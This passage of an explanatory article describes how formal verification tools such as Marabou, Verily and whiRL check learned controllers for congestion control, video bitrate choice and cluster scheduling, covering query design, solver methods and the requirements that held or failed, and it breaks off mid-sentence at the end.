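# Formal verification of three learned networking controllers: Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM

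## The three learned controllers and how a neural network can be checked

Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM are experimental controllers for computer networks and data centres. Aurora sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the Internet, Pensieve picks the quality of streamed video, and DeepRM chooses which waiting job a compute cluster should start next. Engineers usually handle such tasks with hand-written rules. In each of these systems, a small trained neural network makes the decision instead, and any rules it follows exist only as numerical weights, which people cannot read like code. Formal verification is a way to check such a network. It uses automated mathematical proof either to show that a system meets a stated requirement on every input of a stated kind or to find an input on which the requirement fails. Researchers began applying it to these controllers in 2019.

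All three controllers are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. At each step the controller receives an observation, takes an action, and then receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. The network is the policy, which maps observations to actions. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. Nobody programs in a rule such as "slow down when packets go missing". If the trained policy does slow down, that is because slowing down increased the reward in the situations covered by training, and there is no particular reason to count on the same behavior in other situations.

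### Aurora: how fast to send

Many senders share each link on the Internet, and none of them knows the link's capacity or how many others are using it. A sender that goes too slowly wastes capacity, while one that goes too fast fills the buffer in front of the link, which delays everyone's packets and then causes the link to drop them. A sender's only evidence about whether its rate is right comes from the acknowledgements the receiver sends back. Congestion control is the problem of choosing a rate from that evidence, and specialists still disagree about how to do it after three decades of research.

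Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network to make the choice. They called the system Custard until 2019, when they revised the paper, renamed the system Aurora and changed the network's inputs. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, ran the first verification of these controllers on Custard.

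Aurora cuts time into short intervals and holds the sending rate fixed within each. The acknowledgements yield three statistics per interval:

- the latency gradient, positive when delays are growing and negative when they are shrinking;
- the latency ratio, which is the current delay divided by the smallest delay so far on the connection;
- the sending ratio, packets sent divided by packets that arrived, so that 1 means no loss and 2 means that half the packets vanished.

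The network receives these for the last ten intervals, which makes thirty numbers. A completely uncongested link gives 0, 1 and 1 for every interval. The sending rate is not an input, so a sender using a hundredth of the link's capacity and one sending just below capacity can produce identical inputs. Custard did include the sending rate as an input, along with the received rate, loss rate, average latency, latency gradient and reward for each interval.

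The output is a single number, a, which changes the rate as follows:

- new rate = old rate × (1 + αa), if a ≥ 0
- new rate = old rate ÷ (1 − αa), if a < 0

The constant α is 0.025 and damps oscillations. Take a sender at 400 packets per second. An output of 2 moves it to 400 × 1.05 = 420, and an output of −2 in the next interval moves it back to 420 ÷ 1.05 = 400. An output of 0 leaves the rate alone. (The 2018 version, with α = 0.01, has a multiplication in the second line too. Taken literally that would speed the sender up on a negative output, so it is presumably a slip.)

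The reward for an interval is 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss, with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction. An extra percentage point of loss lowers the reward by 20, the same amount that two more packets per second would add.

Aurora's neural network has two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 neurons. Jay and colleagues trained it in their own simulator on links carrying 100 to 500 packets per second (about 1.2 to 6 Mbps with ordinary 1,500-byte packets), with delays of 50 to 500 milliseconds, buffers of 2 to 2,981 packets and random loss of up to 5%. In each run, the sender started at 30% to 150% of the link's bandwidth. One test used an emulated link whose capacity jumped every five seconds to a new value between 16 and 32 Mbps, well above anything in training. Aurora nearly matched the throughput of Google's BBR protocol at significantly lower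 latency, and it beat the research protocol PCC-Vivace on both. Compared with Copa, another recent design, it had 4.2% more throughput but 16% more latency.

That is a strong result for a network with 48 hidden neurons. But in the earlier tests, Custard's throughput dropped sharply on links with a base delay between 40 and 80 milliseconds. Jay and colleagues traced the drop to 2 or 3 milliseconds of noise in the test environment, which was enough to make the network cut its rate. In the 2019 version, they wrote that guarantees about behaviour outside the training conditions would be valuable for getting such a system adopted, but they offered none.

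### Pensieve: which quality to download

Streaming services store a video as chunks of about four seconds, each encoded at several bitrates. The player downloads chunks ahead into a buffer. Chunks at higher bitrates look better but take longer to download. If the buffer runs empty, the video freezes, which is known as rebuffering.

Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, trained a network to choose the bitrate of the next chunk from six options: 300, 750, 1200, 1850, 2850 and 4300 kilobits per second, or 240p up to 1440p. Before each choice the network receives 25 numbers:

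- the throughput measured during each of the last eight downloads;
- how long each of those eight downloads took;
- the size of the next chunk at each of the six bitrates;
- the seconds of video now in the buffer;
- the number of chunks left in the video;
- the bitrate of the last chunk.

Pensieve's network outputs six probabilities, one per bitrate. Some of its 25 inputs are related, since a past throughput multiplied by its download time gives the size of that chunk. Most combinations of 25 numbers would therefore never occur in a real player, which complicates any claim about all inputs.

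The reward is a standard measure of viewing quality. For a video of N chunks it is

QoE = Σ q(Rₙ) − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |q(Rₙ₊₁) − q(Rₙ)|

where Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n, q(Rₙ) its worth to the viewer, and Tₙ the seconds of freezing while it downloads. In the simplest version q is just the bitrate in megabits per second and μ is 4.3, so a single second of freezing wipes out the worth of a chunk at top quality.

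The last term penalises jumps in quality, so switching to a higher bitrate does not raise the score immediately. If the previous chunk came at 0.3 Mbps, another chunk at 0.3 scores 0.3, and a chunk at 4.3 also scores 0.3 after a penalty of 4.0 for the jump. The gain comes with later chunks, if there are any and the connection holds. Mao and colleagues also trained networks on two other versions of q, one of which rewards high definition far more steeply.

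The network runs the throughput history through 128 convolution filters (each computes the same small weighted sum at successive positions along the list), does the same with the chunk sizes, and combines everything in one hidden layer of 128 neurons. A network with 64 filters and 64 neurons had the same average score to within noise. Adding hidden layers lowered the score, at least when the training settings were held fixed.

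Pensieve's training took about four hours in a simulator that gets through 100 hours of video in ten minutes. The throughput recordings came from American broadband and Norwegian 3G. Mao and colleagues used only recordings that averaged under 6 Mbps and never dropped to 0.2 Mbps, reasoning that the right choice is often trivial outside those limits. That is sensible for a benchmark, but the trivial cases are the ones the verifiers later posed, because everyone agrees on the right answer to them.

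On held-out recordings, Pensieve's average score was 12% to 25% higher than the best earlier method's, depending on the network and the version of the reward. It came within 9.6% to 14.3% of an optimum calculated with perfect knowledge of the future. Much of the gain over the earlier method came from less freezing. Pensieve also scored highest in live trials over a cellular connection, a coffee shop's Wi-Fi and a link between Shanghai and Boston.

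### DeepRM: which job to start

*Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) introduced DeepRM, the oldest of the three systems. DeepRM schedules jobs on a cluster with a fixed amount of processor capacity and memory. Jobs arrive over time, each with a known length and resource needs, and a job that has started must run to the end. The aim is a low average slowdown, which is the time from a job's arrival to its completion divided by the job's length. For example, a job that needs two timesteps and finishes six timesteps after arriving has a slowdown of 3.

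The input to DeepRM's network is laid out like an image. For each resource, a grid shows how much of it running jobs have reserved over the next 20 timesteps. Ten slots hold similar grids showing what each of the first ten jobs in the queue would need. A final strip shows how many jobs are waiting behind those ten, up to 60. The network outputs eleven probabilities, one for starting the job in each of the ten slots and one for a "void" action, which means waiting.

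DeepRM's network has only 20 hidden neurons but 89,451 parameters, which implies 4,460 input values. Mao and colleagues tried describing each job with three numbers instead of a grid, but this worked less well, for reasons they said they did not fully understand.

In DeepRM's simulator, time stands still while the network makes valid choices, so it can start several jobs in the same timestep. Each valid choice schedules a job at the first timestep from which the cluster can meet its needs until it completes. Time moves on when the network picks the void action or an invalid action, such as a job that does not fit. In both cases the grids shift by one timestep, new arrivals appear, and nothing else happens. Choosing an invalid action is therefore a second way to wait. It carries no penalty of its own, so nothing in training favored the void action over it.

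The reward in each timestep is the sum of −1/T over all jobs in the system, where T is a job's length. The two-step job above, present for six timesteps, contributes 6 × (−1/2) = −3, which is the negative of its slowdown. Delaying a short job therefore lowers the total reward more than an equally long delay to a long job.

In the training workload, 80% of jobs lasted one to three timesteps and the rest lasted ten to fifteen. Each job needed between a quarter and a half of one resource and at most a tenth of the other. With work arriving at 130% of capacity, DeepRM's average slowdown was 2.81. The best hand-written scheduler in the comparison, which weighs short jobs against tight packing, averaged 4.59, and running the shortest job first averaged 4.89. DeepRM did better because it held some jobs back to keep space free for short jobs about to arrive. At 110% load, it left a job waiting despite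 having room for it in 23.4% of timesteps, and the job was nearly always a long one. Such a wait is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

Mao and colleagues admitted one drawback at the outset: simple heuristics are often easier to explain, understand and verify than a learned scheduler.

### Verification queries

Testing a network means running it on chosen inputs and looking at the outputs, so it covers only the inputs tried. A verification query covers all inputs at once. It consists of a network N, a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output, and a solver determines whether any input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). The solver returns SAT, together with such an x, or UNSAT if none exists. Since P can be a range of real numbers, one query can cover infinitely many inputs, which is the advantage over testing that Kazak and colleagues stress.

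Q usually describes the unwanted behaviour, because a requirement is a claim about every input ("whenever P holds, the output is good"), while the solver searches for one input. The requirement is true exactly when no input satisfying P gives a bad output. For example, to check that Aurora slows down under heavy loss, one writes heavy loss into P and "output is zero or positive" into Q. UNSAT means the requirement holds. SAT means it fails, and the x that the solver returns is a counterexample.

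Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, which introduced the verification tool whiRL, illustrate this with a toy network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons each, and one output y:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(−5x₁ + x₂ + 2)
- h₃ = ReLU(−2h₁ + h₂ + 1)
- h₄ = ReLU(3h₁ + h₂ − 3)
- y = h₃ − 2h₄

ReLU is the function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For the input (1, 1), h₁ is ReLU(4) = 4 and h₂ is ReLU(−2) = 0. Then h₃ is ReLU(−7) = 0, h₄ is ReLU(9) = 9, and y = 0 − 18 = −18.

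Now suppose the requirement is that y is always positive. P places no restriction on the inputs, and Q is y ≤ 0. The answer is SAT, with (1, 1) as a possible counterexample. Evaluating the network once at (1, 1) is enough to confirm that it violates the requirement.

An UNSAT answer takes more work, because failing to find a suitable input doesn't prove that none exists. Suppose Q is y ≥ 5. The input (−1, −4) gives y = 4, and we can prove that no input gives more. Since h₁ is never negative, h₃ is at most h₂ + 1 and h₄ is at least h₂ − 3 (and at least 0). So y is at most h₂ + 1 while h₂ is below 3, and at most 7 − h₂ from there on. The first bound rises towards 4 as h₂ approaches 3, and the second falls from 4 as h₂ increases further. The maximum of y is therefore 4, and the answer is UNSAT.

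### How a solver works through the cases

That argument relied on a trick suited to this particular network, but solvers need a method that always works. Such a method uses the fact that a ReLU's graph is two straight lines joined at zero. When the input is at least zero, the output equals the input (the active case), and when the input is negative, the output is 0 (the inactive case). Once the case is fixed for every neuron, the network becomes a linear formula.

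For (1, 1) in the toy network, h₁ and h₄ are active and h₂ and h₃ are inactive, which gives y = −6x₁ − 12x₂. The same pattern holds wherever x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 0 and 5x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2, except possibly on the boundary. Throughout that wedge y is zero or negative, so every point in it is a counterexample, not just (1, 1). Finding a point that satisfies a set of linear inequalities is linear programming, which computers do quickly even with thousands of variables.

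The number of patterns doubles with each ReLU, so four ReLUs make 16 and n make 2ⁿ. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) noted in *Reluplex* that solvers which enumerate the cases face this exponential growth in practice as well as in theory. Their algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear programming that starts with values that violate some constraints and repairs them step by step. Reluplex gives every neuron two variables, one for the ReLU's input and one for its output, and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU relation, repairing violations as it goes. It splits the problem in two only when repair does not settle a neuron, then tries one case and backtracks if that leads to a contradiction. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, identifies this delay in splitting as the key idea and adds that the worst case is still exponential.

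Many splits are unnecessary because one neuron's case determines another's. In the toy network, if h₁ is inactive then h₃ receives h₂ + 1, which is always positive, so h₃ must be active. This removes four of the 16 patterns. Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance and proved several properties of them. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so full enumeration would mean checking about 10⁹⁰ patterns. Marabou, the solver used to check Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM, began as a from-scratch re-implementation of Reluplex with its own linear programming engine, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024).

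A cleverer algorithm probably could not avoid the explosion altogether, because the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, and that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The checking half follows from the case splits, because a single linear program can confirm or refute a given list of which neurons are active. The hardness half is proved by building logic out of neurons. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then 1 − x is "not x", and 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) is 1 if at least one of the three inputs is true and 0 if none is. The sum of m such clauses reaches m only if all of them hold. A solver that could quickly tell whether the output can reach m would therefore quickly solve 3-SAT, the classic hard problem of satisfying many three-way "or" conditions at once.

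A network's inputs are real numbers, so a proof that uses them to represent true and false must rule out the values in between. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that the original proof by Katz and colleagues did this incorrectly, and that its argument that a proposed solution can be checked efficiently also had a gap. They repaired both parts, so the conclusion stands. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

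### Why these networks were within reach

Sälzer and Lange's repaired proof also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below some fixed limit, however many inputs there are. The difficulty comes from the number of neurons, and these controllers have few. The neuron counts below come from Eliyahu and colleagues.

| System | Input values | Neurons | Outputs | Patterns of active and inactive neurons |
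|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 30 | 48 | 1 | about 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Pensieve | 25 | 384 | 6 | about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ |
| DeepRM | 4,460 | 20 | 11 | 1,048,576 |

DeepRM has by far the largest input but is the easiest by this measure, since running all million linear programs on a computer would be slow but feasible. Pensieve is about as large as the aircraft networks. Eliyahu and colleagues listed 13 such learned systems, for tasks from database queries to compiler settings. The largest with a stated size had about 1,500 neurons, and solvers of the time could handle tens of thousands at the very most. The researchers attribute the small sizes to human experts having already reduced the raw data to a few informative statistics, which left the network less to do.

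Those statistics also make it possible to state requirements mathematically. "No loss and almost no queueing" translates directly into bounds on Aurora's inputs, with sending ratios equal to 1 and latency ratios close to 1. By contrast, nobody can write down inequalities on pixel values that pick out all pictures containing a pedestrian, so researchers verifying image networks have mostly checked only whether tiny changes to one given picture can change the network's answer. It is also fairly clear how a controller's action affects its next observation, which later allowed checks over several steps.

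This second argument applies less well to DeepRM than the first, because DeepRM's inputs are also pixels. The pixels form a diagram with a fixed layout, so "half the processor capacity is in use" can still be translated into bounds on particular inputs. But Kazak and colleagues point out that infinitely many inputs depict that same situation, because the format was meant for visualisation.

The verifiers had to alter the networks to suit the solver. Aurora's and Custard's neurons apply the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped curve with no linear pieces, which Marabou could not handle at the time. Both teams retrained the network with ReLUs and got similar rewards. The retrained network may still behave differently in unusual situations, so a proof or counterexample for it does not automatically apply to the one that Jay and colleagues had tested. Pensieve and DeepRM output probabilities,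 but whiRL needs one definite action. For Pensieve, Eliyahu and colleagues took the bitrate with the highest score, and for DeepRM they trained a variant that gives a definite choice. A controller that draws its action at random from the probabilities would sometimes act differently.

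## The first checks, of single decisions, in 2019

Kazak and colleagues presented their tool, Verily, at a workshop in Beijing in August 2019. Verily turns a requirement on a learned controller into one or more verification queries and passes them to Marabou. As far as its developers knew, nobody had formally verified a controller trained by deep reinforcement learning before. They ran all the checks on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. For DeepRM and Pensieve, they used the trained networks the designers had released. The Custard team supplied its code and data, and Michael Schapira belonged to both teams.

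They posed seven requirements, each for a situation in which the right decision seems obvious:

| Requirement | Situation | Right decision | Result | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM A1 | Half of each resource in use, five small jobs waiting | Start one of them | Fails | Seconds |
| DeepRM A2 | Idle cluster, one large job waiting | Start it | Holds | Seconds |
| DeepRM B1 | Full cluster, five small jobs waiting | Wait | Fails | Seconds |
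| DeepRM B2 | Full cluster, five large jobs waiting | Wait | Fails | Seconds |
| Pensieve A | One chunk left, buffer quite full, fast downloads | Highest bitrate | Fails | About 100 minutes |
| Pensieve B | Buffer almost empty, slow downloads | Lowest bitrate | Fails | About 100 minutes |
| Custard | Constant rate and latency, no loss | Change the rate | Holds | About a minute |

Only two of the seven requirements held. Kazak and colleagues warned against reading too much into the failures. Some of these systems include sanity checks that overrule the network when its decision makes no sense, but Verily examined the network alone. The results also depend heavily on the training data and the length of training, so the same DeepRM or Pensieve design might meet the requirements with better data or more training.

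### DeepRM: four situations on a small cluster

The cluster in these checks has 10 units of processor capacity and 10 units of memory. A small job needs one unit of each for one timestep. A large job needs the whole cluster for 20 timesteps.

Posing A1 means writing "half the cluster is in use and five small jobs are waiting" as conditions on DeepRM's 4,460 inputs. Of these, 400 represent the two cluster grids (10 units by 20 timesteps for each resource), 4,000 represent the ten job slots, and 60 represent the queue behind the slots. Kazak and colleagues fixed the slot and queue inputs at exact values, but gave each grid input a lower and an upper bound because an occupied cell can hold many different numbers.

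DeepRM's output also complicates verification, because the softmax function that turns its eleven scores into probabilities uses exponentials and therefore has no linear pieces. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska describe a way around this in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the most probable action is the one with the highest score. "Waiting is the most probable action" then becomes ten inequalities, each comparing the score for waiting with the score for one slot. B1 and B2 need the opposite condition, that some slot scores higher than waiting. Verily's queries join conditions only with "and", but one can check each slot in a separate query.

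The solver needed only seconds because it had at most 400 of the 4,460 inputs to vary, but this also means that each answer covers very little. We cannot infer from a proof or counterexample for five small jobs whether the property holds for four of them, or for five slightly bigger ones. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, consider it critical for safe deployment to reason about the whole range of states that such controllers meet in practice, whereas these checks covered only four situations on one cluster.

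A1 is the clearest failure of the four. The free half of the cluster has exactly enough room for all five small jobs. Each timestep of delay lowers the reward by one point per job, since a job of length T contributes −1/T per timestep and T is 1 here. DeepRM tends to hold jobs back to make room for short ones, but that does not justify waiting here, because these jobs would finish within the timestep and take no space from jobs that arrive later.

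B1 and B2 are harder to judge. The network can pick a job when the cluster is full, but in DeepRM's simulator, picking a job that does not fit has the same effect as waiting, so the wrong output may do no harm there.

A2 held, but it isn't obvious that starting the large job is right. The job blocks the cluster for 20 timesteps. Delaying it loses only a twentieth of a point per timestep, while a one-timestep job that arrived one timestep after the large job started would lose 19 points while it waited. On a busy cluster, a scheduler that maximised DeepRM's reward might well delay the large job until a quieter moment.

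The training workload that Mao and colleagues described contains neither kind of job. The large jobs are longer and bigger than any in that workload, and the small ones need less of their main resource. The failures are therefore failures to generalise, and Kazak and colleagues' remark about training data applies most strongly to them.

The checks also revealed a problem with DeepRM's input format. The cluster grids show jobs in different colours so that a person can tell them apart. The colours do not affect how much room is left, but the network receives them as numbers, and each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of those numbers. A cell with the value 0.9 therefore counts three times as much as a cell with the value 0.3, although both mean "occupied". Kazak and colleagues found that certain values of such display-only inputs could trigger a bad decision even with all other inputs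 unchanged.

This is a real defect, because a scheduler's decision should not change when only the colours in the diagram change. It also makes the counterexamples slightly less convincing. If the solver can choose each cell's value separately within the bounds, it can give one job several colours at once, which the simulator would never do. Such a counterexample is spurious, meaning that the verifier's model allows it but the real system could not produce it.

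### Pensieve: 160 queries for each requirement

Requirement A describes a viewer with an excellent connection. One chunk of the video remains, the buffer is quite full (Kazak and colleagues give the threshold only as "X%"), and recent chunks all took less than four seconds each to download at the highest bitrate. The network should pick the highest bitrate again. In requirement B, the buffer holds less than four seconds of video, and recent chunks took more than four seconds each even at the lowest bitrate. The network should stay at the lowest bitrate.

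Most of this translates directly into conditions on inputs. The last bitrate and the number of remaining chunks get exact values, and the buffer gets a range. The histories of throughput and download time are harder to specify because each throughput multiplied by its download time must equal the chunk size. At the highest bitrate, a four-second chunk is about 4 × 4.3 = 17.2 megabits. If it took two seconds to download, the throughput must have been about 8.6 Mbps. Without this constraint, the solver could combine a two-second download with a throughput of 1 Mbps and return a counterexample that no player could encounter.

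Marabou could not express the link, because it accepts only linear conditions on the inputs and a product of two unknowns is not linear. The product becomes linear when one factor is known, so Kazak and colleagues fixed all the download times, worked out a realistic range for each throughput, and ran the query. They repeated this for 160 sets of download times, and each query took 40 seconds on average.

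The workaround is good for finding failures, but it is a poor way to prove that there are none. Even if all 160 queries had returned UNSAT, the requirement could still have failed for one of the infinitely many other download times. This didn't matter here, because both requirements failed.

In 55 of the counterexamples to A, the network picked the lowest bitrate, not just one below the highest. In the simplest version of Pensieve's reward, a final chunk at 4.3 Mbps scores 4.3 if the video does not freeze, while one at 0.3 Mbps scores −3.7, which is 0.3 minus a penalty of 4.0 for the drop in quality. A low bitrate can sometimes help later chunks by building up the buffer. The last chunk was a clever choice of test case because no chunks follow it, so no long-term strategy could justify the decision.

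If each query returned one counterexample, the 55 counterexamples mean that about a third of the 160 sets of download times led to the lowest bitrate. The other sets may allow the same mistake, because the solver stops at the first counterexample it finds. The count also doesn't measure how often a viewer would see the mistake, since the inputs that trigger it could fill most of the range or only a tiny part of it.

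Mistakes under requirement B would lose even more points. A chunk at the lowest bitrate is about 1.2 megabits, so a download of more than four seconds means a throughput below 0.3 Mbps. At that speed, a chunk at the next bitrate up takes over ten seconds, at least six seconds longer than one at the lowest. With the buffer almost empty, the video freezes for those six extra seconds, which subtracts about 26 points. The better picture adds no points on that chunk, because the penalty for changing quality cancels the gain.

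Requirement B covers some conditions outside Pensieve's training. The recordings that Mao and colleagues used never dropped to 0.2 Mbps, the speed at which a chunk at the lowest bitrate takes six seconds to download. Of the download times that B covers, only those between four and six seconds are therefore compatible with the recordings. Kazak and colleagues do not report the download times in their counterexamples to B, so it is unclear whether Pensieve fails under its training conditions or only under worse ones. They do not state what they assumed about the sizes of the next chunk at the six bitrates, which are also inputs to the network.

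### Custard: stuck below capacity

For congestion control, Kazak and colleagues asked whether Custard could get stuck at a low sending rate. Suppose Custard is the only sender on a link and is using a small part of the capacity. If its neural network keeps the rate unchanged, it will receive the same statistics in the next interval and make the same decision, so the rest of the capacity will stay unused forever.

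A query for such a steady state imposes these conditions on the input:

- each statistic has the same value throughout the history;
- the received rate equals the sending rate, which can be anything from zero to a fixed maximum;
- loss is zero;
- latency can be anything from 0 to 100 milliseconds;
- the reward has the value that follows from the rate and the latency.

The output condition is that the rate stays the same. The query does not include the link's capacity, so it alone covers links of every capacity.

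Unlike Pensieve's histories, these inputs are easy to relate to one another. In the simple reward that Jay and colleagues used for part of their work, the score for a loss-free interval is its throughput minus its latency, which is a linear function. Custard's network has three hidden layers of 32 neurons each, twice as many neurons as Aurora's, but the solver had only two independent numbers to vary, the rate and the latency. Marabou returned UNSAT, and did so again when Kazak and colleagues let the sending and received rates differ slightly.

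The retrained Custard network therefore never holds its rate in a steady state of this kind. The check covered only an unchanged rate, so it doesn't show that the network speeds up. A network that kept slowing down on an empty link would also pass.

Because the solver has ruled out an output of exactly zero, the output must have the same sign in every steady state that the query covers. The output of a ReLU network varies continuously with its inputs, so it could not be positive in one steady state and negative in another without being zero somewhere in between. Either the network always speeds up in these states, as it should, or it always slows down and the rate falls towards zero.

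Running the network once on any steady state would show whether it speeds up or slows down, but Kazak and colleagues report no such test. Speeding up is far more likely. Their retrained network earned rewards similar to the original's, and in Jay and colleagues' tests the original achieved 80% of capacity on links of up to 80 Mbps. A sender that always slowed down on a free link could hardly do that. Still, the gap in the requirement mattered. In 2021, Eliyahu and colleagues found no case of Aurora holding its rate on a free link, but they did find one in which it kept reducing its rate.

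The query also excludes some other ways of wasting a link. It covers only constant histories, so the solver did not check rates that swing up and down below capacity. The query also assumes that latency does not vary, which rules out the latency noise that made Custard's throughput collapse in the original tests.

The query also assumes that Custard is the only sender on the link. Jay and colleagues had tried two Custard senders on one link and found that they shared it extremely unfairly, with one taking a larger and larger share after a small initial difference.

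### Why one decision was enough

Kazak and colleagues designed Verily to check more than single decisions. In their general method, the solver looks for a chain of up to k inputs, where each input could follow from the previous one and the controller's action. Every counterexample they reported came from k = 2, a chain with a single step.

For these seven requirements, even that step adds nothing. A1 fails if there is a single input with a half-empty cluster and five small jobs for which the network starts none of the jobs. How the cluster got into that state and what happens next are irrelevant. The other requirements for DeepRM and the two for Pensieve work the same way. Custard's requirement concerns an endless loop, but the loop consists of one repeated input, so the solver has to consider the network's output only once. In 2021 Eliyahu and colleagues, three of whom had worked on Verily,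 acknowledged that the earlier checks "boil down to traditional one-shot DNN [deep neural network] verification".

A proof about a single decision is still useful for a system that makes thousands of them. Because A2 holds for every input that fits its description, DeepRM's network will favour starting the large job whenever that situation arises, whatever came before. A counterexample is less informative about the running system, because the controller might never reach that input during normal operation.

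Checking single decisions also gives little indication of how much damage a fault does. Pensieve's mistake under requirement A spoils only the last four seconds of a video, which most viewers would forgive. It would be more serious if Pensieve chose the lowest bitrate for the whole video, or if a scheduler left a job waiting indefinitely. Kazak and colleagues noted that Verily could also check whether a job starts, or the bitrate recovers, within a given number of steps, but they did not run these checks in 2019.

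## Extending the checks to sequences of decisions, 2021

In 2021, two tools made it possible to check many decisions in a row. Eliyahu and colleagues presented whiRL in August, and *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) introduced whiRL 2.0 in October. whiRL searches for misbehaviour in runs of limited length. whiRL 2.0 can also prove that a controller never misbehaves in a given way, however long it runs. Both tools rely on Marabou, which checks a single evaluation of one network, so the two teams had to encode each question about a sequence of decisions as a question about a single, larger network.

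### States and transitions

The method comes from model checking, a branch of formal verification that treats a system as a set of states with transitions between them. Eliyahu and colleagues take a state to be one complete input to the controller's network. If input i can range from lᵢ to uᵢ, the state space S is the box [l₁, u₁] × [l₂, u₂] × …, with one dimension per input. Textbook algorithms search the graph of states for errors by stepping from state to state, which won't work here because a box of real numbers contains infinitely many states.

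The user next defines I(x), which is true if a run can begin in state x. For Aurora, every state is initial, because a sender has to cope with any conditions that arise when routes change or other senders come and go. A Pensieve run begins just after the player downloads the first chunk at the second-lowest bitrate, so all the older entries in the download history are zero.

The transition relation T(x, x′) is true if state x′ can follow state x in one step. A state x determines the network's output N(x), but the next state also depends on the environment. If Aurora raises its rate, the next interval may bring no loss, a little or a lot, depending on the link and competing traffic, which the model does not include. T therefore has to allow many successors for the same state. Eliyahu and colleagues found T the most complex ingredient to define.

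Some parts of T are easy to specify. Aurora's input is a sliding window over the last ten intervals, so each step shifts 27 of the 30 numbers by one place and adds three new ones. Pensieve's histories shift in the same way, the number of remaining chunks drops by one, and the "last bitrate" input must equal the bitrate the network just chose.

That link is much weaker for Aurora. Eliyahu and colleagues write that the network's output determines the sending rate in the newest entry of the history, but none of Aurora's 30 inputs is a sending rate. As published, the rule doesn't limit how the three new statistics depend on the action, so a simulated sender that has just slowed down can experience any amount of loss in the next interval.

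### What counts as a violation

A safety property requires that the system never reaches a bad state. The user defines a condition B(x) that is true for bad states, and B can refer to the network's output as well as its input ("heavy loss, and the network doesn't slow down"). A violation is a run that starts in an initial state and contains a bad one:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ: I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

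Here ∃ means "there exist", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Searching for violations with k fixed in advance is called bounded model checking. It can miss violations that take more than k states to appear, so Eliyahu and colleagues suggest starting with a small k and raising it as time permits.

If every state is initial, though, checking k = 1 is enough to decide a safety property. Any bad state is then a possible starting point, so a query about one state finds a bad state if one exists, and an UNSAT result rules out bad states in runs of every length. Longer runs matter for safety only when the system cannot reach some of the states in the box.

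A liveness property requires that the system eventually reaches a good state, one for which a condition G(x) is true. No finite run can violate it, since the good state might always come one step later. A solver cannot examine an infinite run state by state, but it can look for a loop. If a run returns to an earlier state without passing through a good one, the same steps can repeat forever:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ: I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ) ∧ (xₖ = x₁ ∨ … ∨ xₖ = xₖ₋₁)

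The sign ¬ means "not". For the requirement that Aurora should eventually speed up on an excellent link, a state is not good if its history shows an excellent link and the network does not raise the rate. Every other state is good, including those in which the link has deteriorated, because the requirement applies only to excellent links. The solver therefore searches for a loop in which the link stays excellent and the sender never speeds up.

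Such a loop shows that the problem can last forever, but it will do so only if the outside world supplies the same observations on every round. How likely that is depends on the system. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, searched for loops in networks that steer a small wheeled robot towards a target. In one simulated case, the robot turned right, then left, and was back where it had started. Nothing else in the arena moved and the network was deterministic, so the robot repeated the two turns indefinitely. With one more obstacle to its left, the input changed and the robot reached its target. All 780 candidate networks had a success rate of at least 96% in training, but experiments on a real robot confirmed that the policies the checks had singled out were flawed. Conditions on an Internet link are much less stable than in an arena,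 and small changes in other people's traffic might well break a loop that Aurora could otherwise stay in.

Randomness in the controller can also break a loop. Eliyahu and colleagues mention this as one reason designers let some controllers choose actions at random.

### Runs that never repeat a state

Looking for loops is enough if the number of states is finite. Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002) explain in *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* that an infinite run through finitely many states must eventually revisit one. Cutting the run at that point gives a path that leads into a loop, a shape they describe as a lasso.

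With real-valued states, a run can go on forever without repeating a state. Suppose an observation halves at each step, going 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and the only good state is 0. The run never reaches 0 and never visits the same state twice, so the loop query cannot find it for any k. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that bounded model checking cannot detect such violations. An UNSAT answer to the loop query therefore does not rule out a longer loop or a run that never loops.

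Pensieve has a more practical version of the same problem. One of its inputs is the number of chunks left in the video, which falls by one with every decision, so no state can recur. The loop query requires xₖ to equal an earlier state, so it returns UNSAT and the check passes for any network, even one that always picks the lowest quality.

Eliyahu and colleagues get around this by dropping the loop. Their bounded liveness query asks only for a run without good states from position l to position k:

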